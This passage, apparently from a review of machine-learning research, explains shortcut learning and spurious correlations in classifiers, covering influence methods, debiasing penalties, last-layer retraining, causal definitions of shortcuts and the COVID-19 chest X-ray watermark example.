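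They then checked whether the full model preferred the correct test sentence to an incorrect counterpart, such as "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", and whether the filtered model did not. That result would show that the model had learned the preference from the removed sentences. Finally, they checked whether three influence methods gave the removed sentences high scores. They measured each training example's influence on the correct sentence alone, and also subtracted its influence on the incorrect sentence. The two sentences share most of their words, so the subtraction should cancel much of the influence unrelated to the property.

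On average, the most influential training examples were relevant, but they did not always have the property. The property, the size of the model and the method all affected how often they had it and in what other ways they were relevant. A high influence score may therefore show that a training example matters, but not which of its features is responsible. For example, a photograph of a dark cat on a sofa may be influential because of the fur, the ears or the sofa.

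The full and filtered models started from the same weights but received their training data in different orders, so random variation could explain some of their disagreements. The results still fit earlier findings that Sindlinger and colleagues review. In one, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. In another, a keyword search was better than an influence method at finding text that stated the fact.

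### Statistics of a language model's training text

When retraining is too expensive, researchers can try to use existing models to estimate the effect of training data. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) did this for models that fill in a missing word, as in "Barack Obama was born in [blank]". They wanted to know whether a model chooses the place that appears most often in the same sentence as "Barack Obama" in its training text, regardless of the question.

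Elazar and colleagues could look for this effect within a single trained model because each name appears with different words. They compared the object that appears most often with a subject to the next most common one. For the web browser Safari, these were Apple, which appeared with it in 269 sentences, and Google, which appeared with it in 256. They also tested sentences where the usual answer was unlikely to be correct, such as "Safari was sold to [blank]", to separate knowledge of the fact from reliance on co-occurrence.

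To turn the comparison into a causal estimate, they drew a causal graph and used the backdoor formula,

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z = z)\,P(Z = z).$$

Here $X$ is whether an object is the one that appears most often with the subject, $Y$ is whether the model predicts that object, and $Z$ is the number of sentences that contain both the subject and the object, grouped into five ranges. The formula compares objects within each range and averages the results.

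Being the most common companion made an object 18.5 percentage points more likely to be BERT-base's prediction. Across 25 similar models with different random seeds, the average effect was 17.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the result depends little on the particular training run. The effect was much smaller, at 5.8 points, in a RoBERTa model trained on the same text. That model relied more than BERT-base on the object that most often accompanied the wording of the question, with an effect of 16.6 points compared with 12.4.

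Models with random, untrained weights are a useful check because training data cannot have affected them. Their estimated effects for the subject's most common companion were all within half a point of zero, but some for the wording of the question were as large as 3.6 points in either direction. The 3.1-point wording effect for one of the trained models is therefore not convincing.

The causal interpretation holds only if the graph includes every common cause of co-occurrence and prediction. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot test this assumption with the data. One possible common cause missing from their graph is how often an object appears in the whole corpus. A frequently mentioned country is more likely to be the object that co-occurs most often with a given subject, and a model may also favour it as a default answer.

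Retraining provides some independent support. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which removing or anonymising mentions of the people and places in a fact made models less likely to learn it. One also found that co-occurrence does not fully explain which facts a model learns.

### Changing the training settings

Training also depends on hyperparameters, settings such as the optimiser, the distribution of the initial weights and the strength of regularisation. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) asked whether changing these settings affects heatmap explanations in the same way as it affects predictions. They used 30,000 small image classifiers with the same architecture and random seed, which other researchers had trained with randomly chosen settings.

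For two settings that produce outputs $a$ and $b$ on the same image, they measured the effect as

$$k(a,a) - 2k(a,b) + k(b,b),$$

where $k$ is a similarity kernel. With the kernel given earlier for independence tests, this equals $2 - 2k(a,b)$, which is 0 for identical outputs and approaches 2 for very different ones. The formula works for heatmaps as well as predictions. They could therefore check whether settings that strongly affected one also strongly affected the other.

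Karimi and colleagues found that the correlation was moderate at best for all four heatmap methods they tested. To estimate how much of the effect on heatmaps passed through the predictions, they shuffled the predictions and recomputed the heatmaps. For two of the methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the effect bypassed the predictions. They also compared the heatmaps with an ideal "explanation" that just repeats the prediction, and the heatmaps of more accurate classifiers were further from it.

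They regard this as a warning about heatmaps, but part of the effect may be legitimate. The ear rule and the colour rule both output "cat" for a dark cat with pointed ears, but a good explanation should highlight the ears for the first rule and the fur for the second. A heatmap that depended only on the prediction would be the same for both.

Comparing classifiers of similar accuracy also weakens the causal evidence. The full collection is close to a randomised experiment because the settings were chosen at random. But settings affect accuracy, so selecting classifiers of similar accuracy can create associations between settings that were independent in the full collection. The results still give us a reason not to infer a change in feature use from a changed heatmap alone, though they come from networks with only 4,970 weights and may not apply to larger ones.

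### Penalising dependence on the spurious feature

A developer who knows about a spurious feature can keep the training photographs and change the loss. Adversarial debiasing adds a penalty when the network's internal representation or output depends on the feature. A common version trains a second network to predict the feature from the representation, and trains the classifier to make that prediction harder. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues argue that the penalty should apply only to dependence that remains once the label is known.

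They consider data in which the label $L$ depends only on a signal $S$, but the spurious feature $B$ is associated with that signal during training. In the linear case, $L = \zeta S$ and $B = \alpha S + \beta B^*$, where $B^*$ is independent of $S$. An ideal classifier outputs $L$, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L, B) = \zeta\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(S).$$

If the training data are biased, the ideal classifier's output is statistically dependent on $B$, so a penalty on all dependence penalizes the ideal classifier. Among examples with the same label, however, its output is constant and therefore independent of $B$.

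The least-squares cat classifier shows what the wrong penalty can do. We can choose the weights that give the smallest squared error under each requirement, again with $r = 0.8$:

| Requirement on colour and score | Ear weight | Colour weight | Score of a light cat, $c = 1$ | Score of a dark cat, $c = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.265 | 0.588 | −0.324 | 0.853 |
| Uncorrelated overall | 0.265 | −0.212 | 0.476 | 0.053 |
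| Uncorrelated within each species | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Using ears alone would leave the score correlated with colour overall. To remove that correlation, least squares must give colour a negative weight, so the classifier still uses colour, but in the opposite direction. Requiring the score to be uncorrelated with colour within each species gives the same weights as training on balanced data.

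Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues first tested the idea on small images of crosses and squares. In the 600 training images, every cross was green and every square violet, with some noise in the exact shade. In the test images, shape and colour were independent. A network trained to recognise shape reached 81.9% accuracy without a penalty. Four earlier debiasing methods reached 73.6% to 77.1%, and three versions of the conditional penalty reached 84.0% to 85.4%. Each figure is an average of 100 runs.

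They also compared otherwise similar penalties with and without conditioning on the label, which is better evidence that conditioning made the difference. With a penalty based on mutual information, accuracy was 58.3% without conditioning and 84.0% with it. With one based on HSIC, the kernel measure used in some of the observational tests, accuracy was 74.4% and 84.6%, respectively. But they tuned all the methods on unbiased validation images, which a developer with only biased data would not have.

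On the cat and dog photographs, the differences were smaller. These are accuracies on the test set without the imposed bias, with the two HSIC penalties:

| Dark dogs and light cats, as a share of each species in training | No penalty | Penalty on all dependence | Penalty within each species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
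| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% |
| 80% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| 100% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% |

Across the eight biased training sets that contained exceptions, the conditional penalty was on average 2.6 points better than the unconditional one, but less than one point better than no penalty. Changing the data had a much larger effect. At 10%, balancing the photographs added 5.9 points, while the penalty added 0.1. At 0% and 100%, colour does not vary within a species, so the conditional penalty had nothing to act on.

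The penalty also did not eliminate the dependence it targeted. For the training sets with 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% in the table, two independence tests showed that the scores of all three networks still depended on fur colour within each species. This may be why accuracy improved so little.

The method is also unsuitable if the feature affects the label itself. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues give the example of predicting absence from work, where a developer may want to ignore differences between men and women that arise from pregnancy. In this example, sex affects how long employees are absent, so the label depends on sex even outside the training data.

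### Using auxiliary labels

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally motivated shortcut removal using auxiliary labels*, also assume that developers can label the spurious feature during training. The classifier does not need these auxiliary labels when it makes predictions. Their method combines a penalty derived from the causal graph with a change in how much each example counts. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, give the weight for an example with label $y$ and auxiliary label $v$ as

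$$u(y, v) = \frac{P(Y = y)\,P(V = v)}{P(Y = y,\, V = v)}.$$

In the cat collection, the weight is $0.25/0.45 \approx 0.56$ for a dark cat and $0.25/0.05 = 5$ for a light cat. The group of 450 dark cats and the group of 50 light cats therefore each count as 250 animals. Colour and species are no longer associated in the weighted data, although the photographs are unchanged.

This also removes the conflict between the two kinds of penalty. In the weighted data, the covariance of colour and score equals the colour weight $w_s$, so penalising all dependence no longer pushes that weight below zero. The method therefore achieves much of the effect of rebalancing the data by changing the loss instead.

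Like rebalancing, it can't be used if the collection contains no light cats, because the formula would divide by zero. Makar and colleagues focus on cases where a classifier could do equally well on ordinary test data without the shortcut. They report that their approach needs fewer examples than standard regularisation even when there is no shortcut to remove.

Their weighting formula assumes that the label and the auxiliary label each have only two values. Zheng and Makar extend the approach to many auxiliary labels of any kind, such as the age and sex of a patient and the type of camera used for an eye scan. They first use conditional independence tests to select the labels that affect the image directly and are associated with the diagnosis. They can then ignore labels such as a patient's sugar intake, which may cause eye disease but probably does not otherwise change how the eye looks.

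### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier's final layer combines the features computed by the earlier layers into a score for each category. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, discarded this layer after ordinary training, kept all the earlier weights, and fitted a new final layer on a small dataset in which every combination of label and spurious feature was equally common.

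They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any such combination. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The four combinations have 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56 training images, and the two small groups have mismatched backgrounds. These are the results for four datasets:

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
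| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, sentence pairs | negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | mentions of groups such as women or Muslims | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its frequency in the biased training data, where the spurious feature is useful. Worst-group accuracies for Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network with group labels, ranged from 1.5 points lower to 3 points higher.

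Success on these datasets shows that the earlier layers already gave a linear classifier enough information about the core feature. The spurious feature may still have affected those layers. If the earlier layers of the cat classifier output the ear measurement and the colour separately, a new final layer can assign a weight of 0.5 to the ears and 0 to the colour. If they output only the combined value $0.265c + 0.588s$, a new final layer can rescale that value but cannot separate the ears from the colour.

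Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on Waterbirds images with different degrees of bias, and tested each on the original backgrounds and on plain grey:

| Training images with matching background | Worst group, original backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised birds well against a grey background. But these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may already have supplied good bird features, so we can't tell from this result whether biased training alone would produce them.

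Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images, much like those used by Shah and colleagues. The simple half matched the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images. At 99% and 95%, a new final layer could use the complex half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. At 100%, this still worked well when the complex half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but less well when it showed a car or truck. These results support the idea that each explanation in the dispute over suppressed core features is correct under different conditions.

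Retraining only the final layer can also be much less effective than retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet-trained network on images whose shape suggests one category and texture another. The network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Fitting a new final layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The earlier layers therefore account for much of the network's reliance on texture.

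Last-layer retraining changes both the final weights and the data used to fit them, so an improvement could come from either. Earlier work found that the method improves worst-group accuracy even when the new data have the same imbalance as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that a new last layer was much better than the old one when the groups in the new data were more equal, but no better when the group balance was the same as in the training data. These results did not support their initial hypothesis that fitting the layer on images the network had not been trained on was enough to help.

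They conclude that the methods behind the earlier finding had balanced the groups indirectly. In CelebA, for example, about 1% of the training images show blond men and 14% show blond women. Giving blond and non-blond people equal total weight raises the share of blond men to about 3%, without using gender labels. Another method gives more weight to examples that the original network classifies badly, which tend to be exceptions to the spurious correlation.

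Results on medical images are less encouraging. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that last-layer retraining can raise worst-group accuracy, but that the retrained classifiers remain susceptible to spurious correlations. A classifier can score higher on the worst group and still use the spurious feature, so it would help to edit that feature in test images and compare how much the predictions change before and after retraining.

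## When is an influential feature a shortcut?

Ears affect the ear rule's predictions just as fur colour affects the colour rule's, so we can't tell a core feature from a shortcut only by seeing that an edit changes the score. We also have to judge whether the feature's relation to the label will hold where people use the classifier.

Judging whether an influential feature is a shortcut can be hard even with medical knowledge. *RoentMod* describes an image model that adds signs of disease to chest X-rays. Adding one disease to X-rays with no findings also raised existing classifiers' predictions for other diseases, which the paper treats as a sign of potential shortcuts. But fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia, and the two can occur together, so some of the increase may be reasonable.

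### Paths between the watermark and the disease

*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) uses causal graphs to judge whether an influential feature is a shortcut. In the paper's example, a classifier learns to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays taken at four hospitals. Some hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each prints its own watermark on its X-rays, so the watermark helps to predict the diagnosis. The developers also want to use the classifier at a fifth hospital, which prints no watermark.

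In the graph, COVID-19 directly affects lung opacity (cloudy areas on the X-ray). It also affects the watermark indirectly, by influencing which hospital admits the patient. Bellamy and colleagues classify features by their open paths to the prediction target, which are the paths that can carry an association. A path is "conserved" if it is the same in training and deployment.

- A **non-shortcut feature** has only conserved open paths to the target. Lung opacity is one, because the infection should affect the lungs at any hospital.
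- A **shortcut feature** has at least one open path that is not conserved. The watermark is one, because its path does not exist at the fifth hospital.
- An **irrelevant feature**, such as the number of ribs, has no open path to the target in the training data.

Both lung opacity and the watermark are effects of COVID-19 in this graph, so the direction of the arrows doesn't separate them. Bellamy and colleagues show that a shortcut can arise from several structures:

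| In training | In deployment |
| --- | --- |
| The target affects the feature | That effect is absent |
| A common cause affects the target and the feature | They no longer share that cause |
| The feature affects the target | That effect is absent |

They add that paths through a common effect could also produce shortcuts, as enrolment did in the Parkinson's study.

The bottom row means that even a cause of the label can be a shortcut. For example, a patient's ward might affect the risk of infection in a hospital with one badly ventilated ward, but not elsewhere. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness* (2024) also distinguishes shortcut variables that cause the outcome from those confounded with it. If the variable is a cause, a change in its frequency also changes the frequency of the outcome, which violates an assumption of methods designed for confounded variables.

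Experts may disagree about the causal graph and still agree that the watermark is a shortcut. For example, if an outbreak infects people in one city and they go to the nearest hospital, location is a common cause of the disease and the watermark, but the association between the two still disappears at the fifth hospital.

### Four definitions applied to the watermark

Li and colleagues summarise the causal definition of a shortcut as a correlation that is non-causal and therefore unreliable. This differs slightly from what Bellamy and colleagues propose, because COVID-19 causally affects the watermark in their graph. Under a more common definition, associated with Geirhos and colleagues, a shortcut works on data like the training data but fails under distribution shift.

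*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* uses conditional independence instead. It calls $z_s$ spurious, relative to a core feature $z_c$ and label $y$, if

$$z_s \not\perp\!\!\!\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_c \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_s \perp\!\!\!\perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_c.$$

During training, the spurious feature gives information about the label that the core feature does not, but in deployment it adds none. Shortcut learning is when a predictor relies on such a feature.

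The paper's application is unusual because what the predictor should ignore can be proved mathematically. The paper's models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. Some algorithms only compare solutions to see which is better, so they behave the same when the scale of the solutions' scores is stretched without changing their order. Yet this stretching reduced one model's $R^2$, the coefficient of determination, from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching doesn't affect scored 0.45 on both the original and stretched problems. For algorithms that use the scores themselves, the same stretching can change which algorithm does better, so information about the scale may be relevant.

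Li and colleagues define shortcuts by errors on conflicting examples. Let $\Omega_\alpha$ be the pairs of inputs that differ in feature $\alpha$ but share the same value of feature $\beta$, and let $\Omega_\beta$ be the reverse. For each set of pairs, they compute

$$S_k = P(\text{same prediction} \mid \Omega_k) - P(\text{same true label} \mid \Omega_k).$$

A low $S_\alpha$ means that the classifier often separates inputs that differ in $\alpha$ even though they belong together. Feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, and the "shortcut bias" is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$.

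We can apply all four definitions to an invented version of the watermark case. Half of the patients have COVID-19. Lung opacity appears in 90% of these patients and 10% of the others. One hospital's watermark appears on 80% of the X-rays from patients with COVID-19 and 20% of the X-rays from the others. Opacity and the watermark are independent given the diagnosis. The classifier predicts COVID-19 exactly when the watermark is present.

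At the fifth hospital, this classifier never predicts COVID-19, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. The watermark also adds information in training: a patient with lung opacity has a 97% chance of COVID-19 with the watermark and 69% without it. At the fifth hospital, it adds nothing. Among pairs that differ only in the watermark, the predictions always differ although 68% of the pairs share a diagnosis, so $S_\alpha = -0.68$. Among pairs that differ only in opacity, the predictions always match although only 32% share a diagnosis, so $S_\beta = 0.68$, and the shortcut bias is 0.68. All four definitions make the watermark a shortcut, but small changes to the case make them disagree:

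| Case | Path not conserved | Fails under shift | Extra information only in training | Errors on conflicting pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermark rule, fifth hospital | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Watermark rule, original hospitals only | no | no | no | yes |
| Classifier uses only opacity, fifth hospital | yes | no | spurious but unused | no |
| Watermark rule, fifth hospital, opacity matches every diagnosis | yes | yes | no | yes |
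| Watermark rule, new hospital with the watermark on 60% of COVID-19 and 40% of other X-rays | unclear | yes | no | yes |

The "unclear" is there because Bellamy and colleagues don't define numerically when a path counts as conserved, a limitation they acknowledge. Their classification describes the feature and the settings rather than a particular classifier, so the watermark is still a shortcut feature even when the classifier ignores it.

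The information-based definition has a serious problem when opacity matches every diagnosis. The watermark then adds no information about the diagnosis beyond what opacity provides, even in training, but gradient descent can still give it weight if it is easier to learn. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes perfectly informative core features alongside imperfect spurious ones as one of the most canonical settings in this field.

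The conflicting-pairs definition has the opposite problem, because it counts too much as a shortcut. Suppose the classifier uses only opacity, which gives the best accuracy available from these two features. Opacity is then a shortcut relative to the *watermark*, with a bias of 0.32, because opacity sometimes misleads the classifier. Li and colleagues prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut, but they require a core feature to match the label on every input. They also prove that if such a feature exists, any classifier with accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 has a shortcut relative to it. That shortcut can often be the classifier's own output, so even a classifier whose errors are caused by blurry images would have a shortcut. Their measure is more useful for comparing a classifier's reliance on two named features than for deciding whether either is a shortcut.

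A classifier can lose accuracy in a new setting for reasons other than a shortcut, such as a change in what the label means. In practice, it seems best to combine the causal classification with an intervention on the input. The watermark is then a shortcut if its relation to the diagnosis won't hold in deployment and the trained classifier responds to it.

### Are causes of the label safer?

A popular rule is to train only on features that cause the label. If the process that produces the label stays the same and the classifier has all of the label's direct causes, using only those causes provably gives the smallest worst-case error under arbitrarily large interventions on the features. But the worst case may be very different from the settings where people use a classifier.

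*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested the rule on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, Nastl and Hardt used research and expert advice to select features that almost certainly affect the label ("causal") and a larger set that plausibly do ("arguably causal"). They trained about 42,000 models and tested them on people from the training domains and from new ones.

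One task is to predict whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups. The causal set contains 4 of the 25 features: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set has 17, including obesity and diet, which may affect diabetes and also be affected by it. Six features, including high blood pressure, are "anti-causal", meaning that diabetes affects them.

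In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features had the best accuracy in both the old and new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, they lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models when moved to a new domain. The exception was hospital mortality, where the causal models had the smaller drop because they predicted the more common outcome. In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run algorithms designed to find stable causal relations, those algorithms did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

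The causal sets were often tiny, with only 5 of 7,491 features in the hospital-mortality task. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the majority label, which reflects missing information more than stability. The larger arguably causal sets are a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, models using them lost accuracy in new domains by an amount indistinguishable from the loss of models using all features, so they gave no clear advantage in stability either.

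Adding anti-causal features, which are effects of the label, improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives a skin-cancer example that helps explain this. One symptom changes between two populations because their skin tones differ, while another may stay the same. If the second symptom does stay the same, a model can use it alongside the causes of cancer without losing stability, and may predict better.

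*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation. Hidden common causes of the features and the label may differ between settings, and non-causal features can partially measure these hidden causes. A model restricted to observed causes then loses information it needs to adjust to the new setting. In the paper's simulations, a regression on one observed cause also learns a relation with the wrong sign because it lacks the hidden variable.

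Other results are consistent with this. In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), a model given all variables did even better than the version restricted to causal variables. *CAFE* (2026) provides more support for causal methods. On census data, its causally guided features retained 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance across changes of state and year. However, it uses an approximate causal graph to guide how it builds features, rather than excluding everything that isn't a cause.

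Relying on a watermark is still risky. In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025), raising the association between trucks and white paint in training from 0.75 to 0.9 lowered truck detection on an unbiased test set by 21%. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added extreme spurious correlations to clinical data, and ordinary models did worse than chance when the correlations reversed.

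Nastl and Hardt's simulations also suggest that causal features do best only after a strong shift. The researchers say their findings don't contradict the theory but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold for data like theirs. Their results are good evidence against discarding every non-causal feature by default, but they don't show that any particular one is harmless, and they don't cover images.

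One odd result suggests that using a causal feature can also make a classifier generalize worse. Some models that predicted whether a student would answer a question correctly did better in new domains without the feature recording which skill the question tested. That skill almost certainly affects whether the student gets the answer right. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for this result.

### A diagnosis for the watermark

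To diagnose the watermark, a developer needs to answer four questions:

| Question | Test | What it requires beyond the training set and classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it associated with the label in training? | Compare its frequency across diagnoses | Someone must record the watermark |
| Does it affect predictions at inference? | Add, remove or swap it and rerun the classifier | An edit that changes nothing else relevant |
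| Did it alter the weights? | Retrain with the association removed and compare | Control of training, and repeated runs |
| Will the association persist? | Compare the training and deployment settings | Domain knowledge, data from deployment, or both |

The best evidence comes from the study that inspired the watermark example, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020). They edited laterality markers, which show the left or right side of the body. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays, from published figures and other online sources, with 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single US hospital. The two groups of X-rays had different styles of marker, so marker style was associated with the label.

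DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first X-ray and rose by 13.85 for the second, a roughly million-fold increase in the odds. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the log odds as much, and only about four raised them as much. This is strong evidence that markers affect the classifier's output, although the figures come from one pair of X-rays.

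Like the edits to the horse pictures, this swap tests only the inference route. The network began with weights trained on everyday photographs and could have acquired some sensitivity to printed letters from them. The two-by-two design would also test the training route. It would compare this network with one trained on X-rays whose marker style is unrelated to the diagnosis, testing both networks on marked and unmarked images.

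The unmarked images matter because a cue can reduce the weight a core feature gets in training and then be absent at inference, as with hidden fur colour. Suppose lung opacity is a noisy measurement like the ears in the least-squares example, with normally distributed noise, and the watermark matches the diagnosis 80% of the time. Opacity gets a weight of 0.39 in training, compared with 0.5 when the watermark is uninformative. The developer then sets the watermark's weight to zero, so editing the watermark no longer changes any prediction.

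If the hospital raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.5, the classifier trained with the informative watermark detects 39% of COVID-19 patients, and the other detects 50%. The classifier no longer relies on the watermark as a shortcut, but the watermark's presence in training still causes missed diagnoses. Lowering the threshold would fix this, though perhaps not in a classifier with several core features.

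As with fur colour, we can't tell from the training set or the classifier whether the association will persist. But we have reason to expect it to fail, because we know that a marker's style depends on the hospital and has no medical connection to the disease.

Researchers can test that expectation on data from another setting. DeGrave and colleagues' classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The drop remained when the team counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because many COVID-19 X-rays in the first dataset came from publications and might have shown more visible disease, which could also have explained the drop. Classifiers trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the first dataset, so collecting all the images in one region had not solved the problem.

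A few cases from a new hospital may not be enough to choose between classifiers. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues show that the number of labelled cases needed to reliably choose the best of several candidate models is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the models' average squared errors in the new setting. Halving the gap roughly doubles the number of cases needed. Causal knowledge helps by narrowing the list of candidates, and is most useful when the shift is large enough to create a wide gap.

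### Features that nobody listed

The diagnosis tests only a feature that someone has already named, so it cannot show that a classifier uses no shortcuts. Bellamy and colleagues recommend cropping out the watermarks before training. But X-ray machines from different manufacturers also leave an invisible "signature" in the image, which a network can use to infer the hospital. Patient position can also affect the prediction. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders in one X-ray to the top corners, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 6.57.

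Developers can sensibly start with lists of known problems, such as the scanner models, chest drains, laterality markers and rulers mentioned in *SHORTKIT-ML*. They can also train a second network to identify the hospital from the cropped X-rays. If it succeeds, the images still contain information about the hospital, though the diagnostic classifier may not use it. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* makes a similar distinction for sensitive attributes by measuring how strongly a model encodes the attribute, then testing whether that encoding correlates with measures of fairness.

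Researchers can use generative models to look for influential features without listing candidates first. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* describes a test in which researchers printed the word "PNEUMONIA" in the corner of every abnormal training X-ray. When they used a generative model to make normal X-rays look abnormal to the classifier, the generative model changed only that corner. DeGrave and colleagues' generative networks altered markers and image borders as well as the lungs.

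A person still has to recognise what changed, which is easy for a printed word and much harder for scanner noise. *Mask of Truth* found that a classifier for enlarged hearts used pacemakers, a feature that doctors can easily understand. But when the researchers removed the heart from the images, heatmaps highlighted areas near the edges for no apparent reason. The paper warns that explanations of single images may miss noise that a scanner adds to every image.

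Testing a classifier at a new hospital can reveal that it uses an unlisted shortcut, but not which one, and only if the shortcut's association with the disease doesn't hold there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both of their datasets. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both, a classifier could use sex as a cue and still do well at the new hospital. The problem would appear only in a population where the association between sex and COVID-19 was different.
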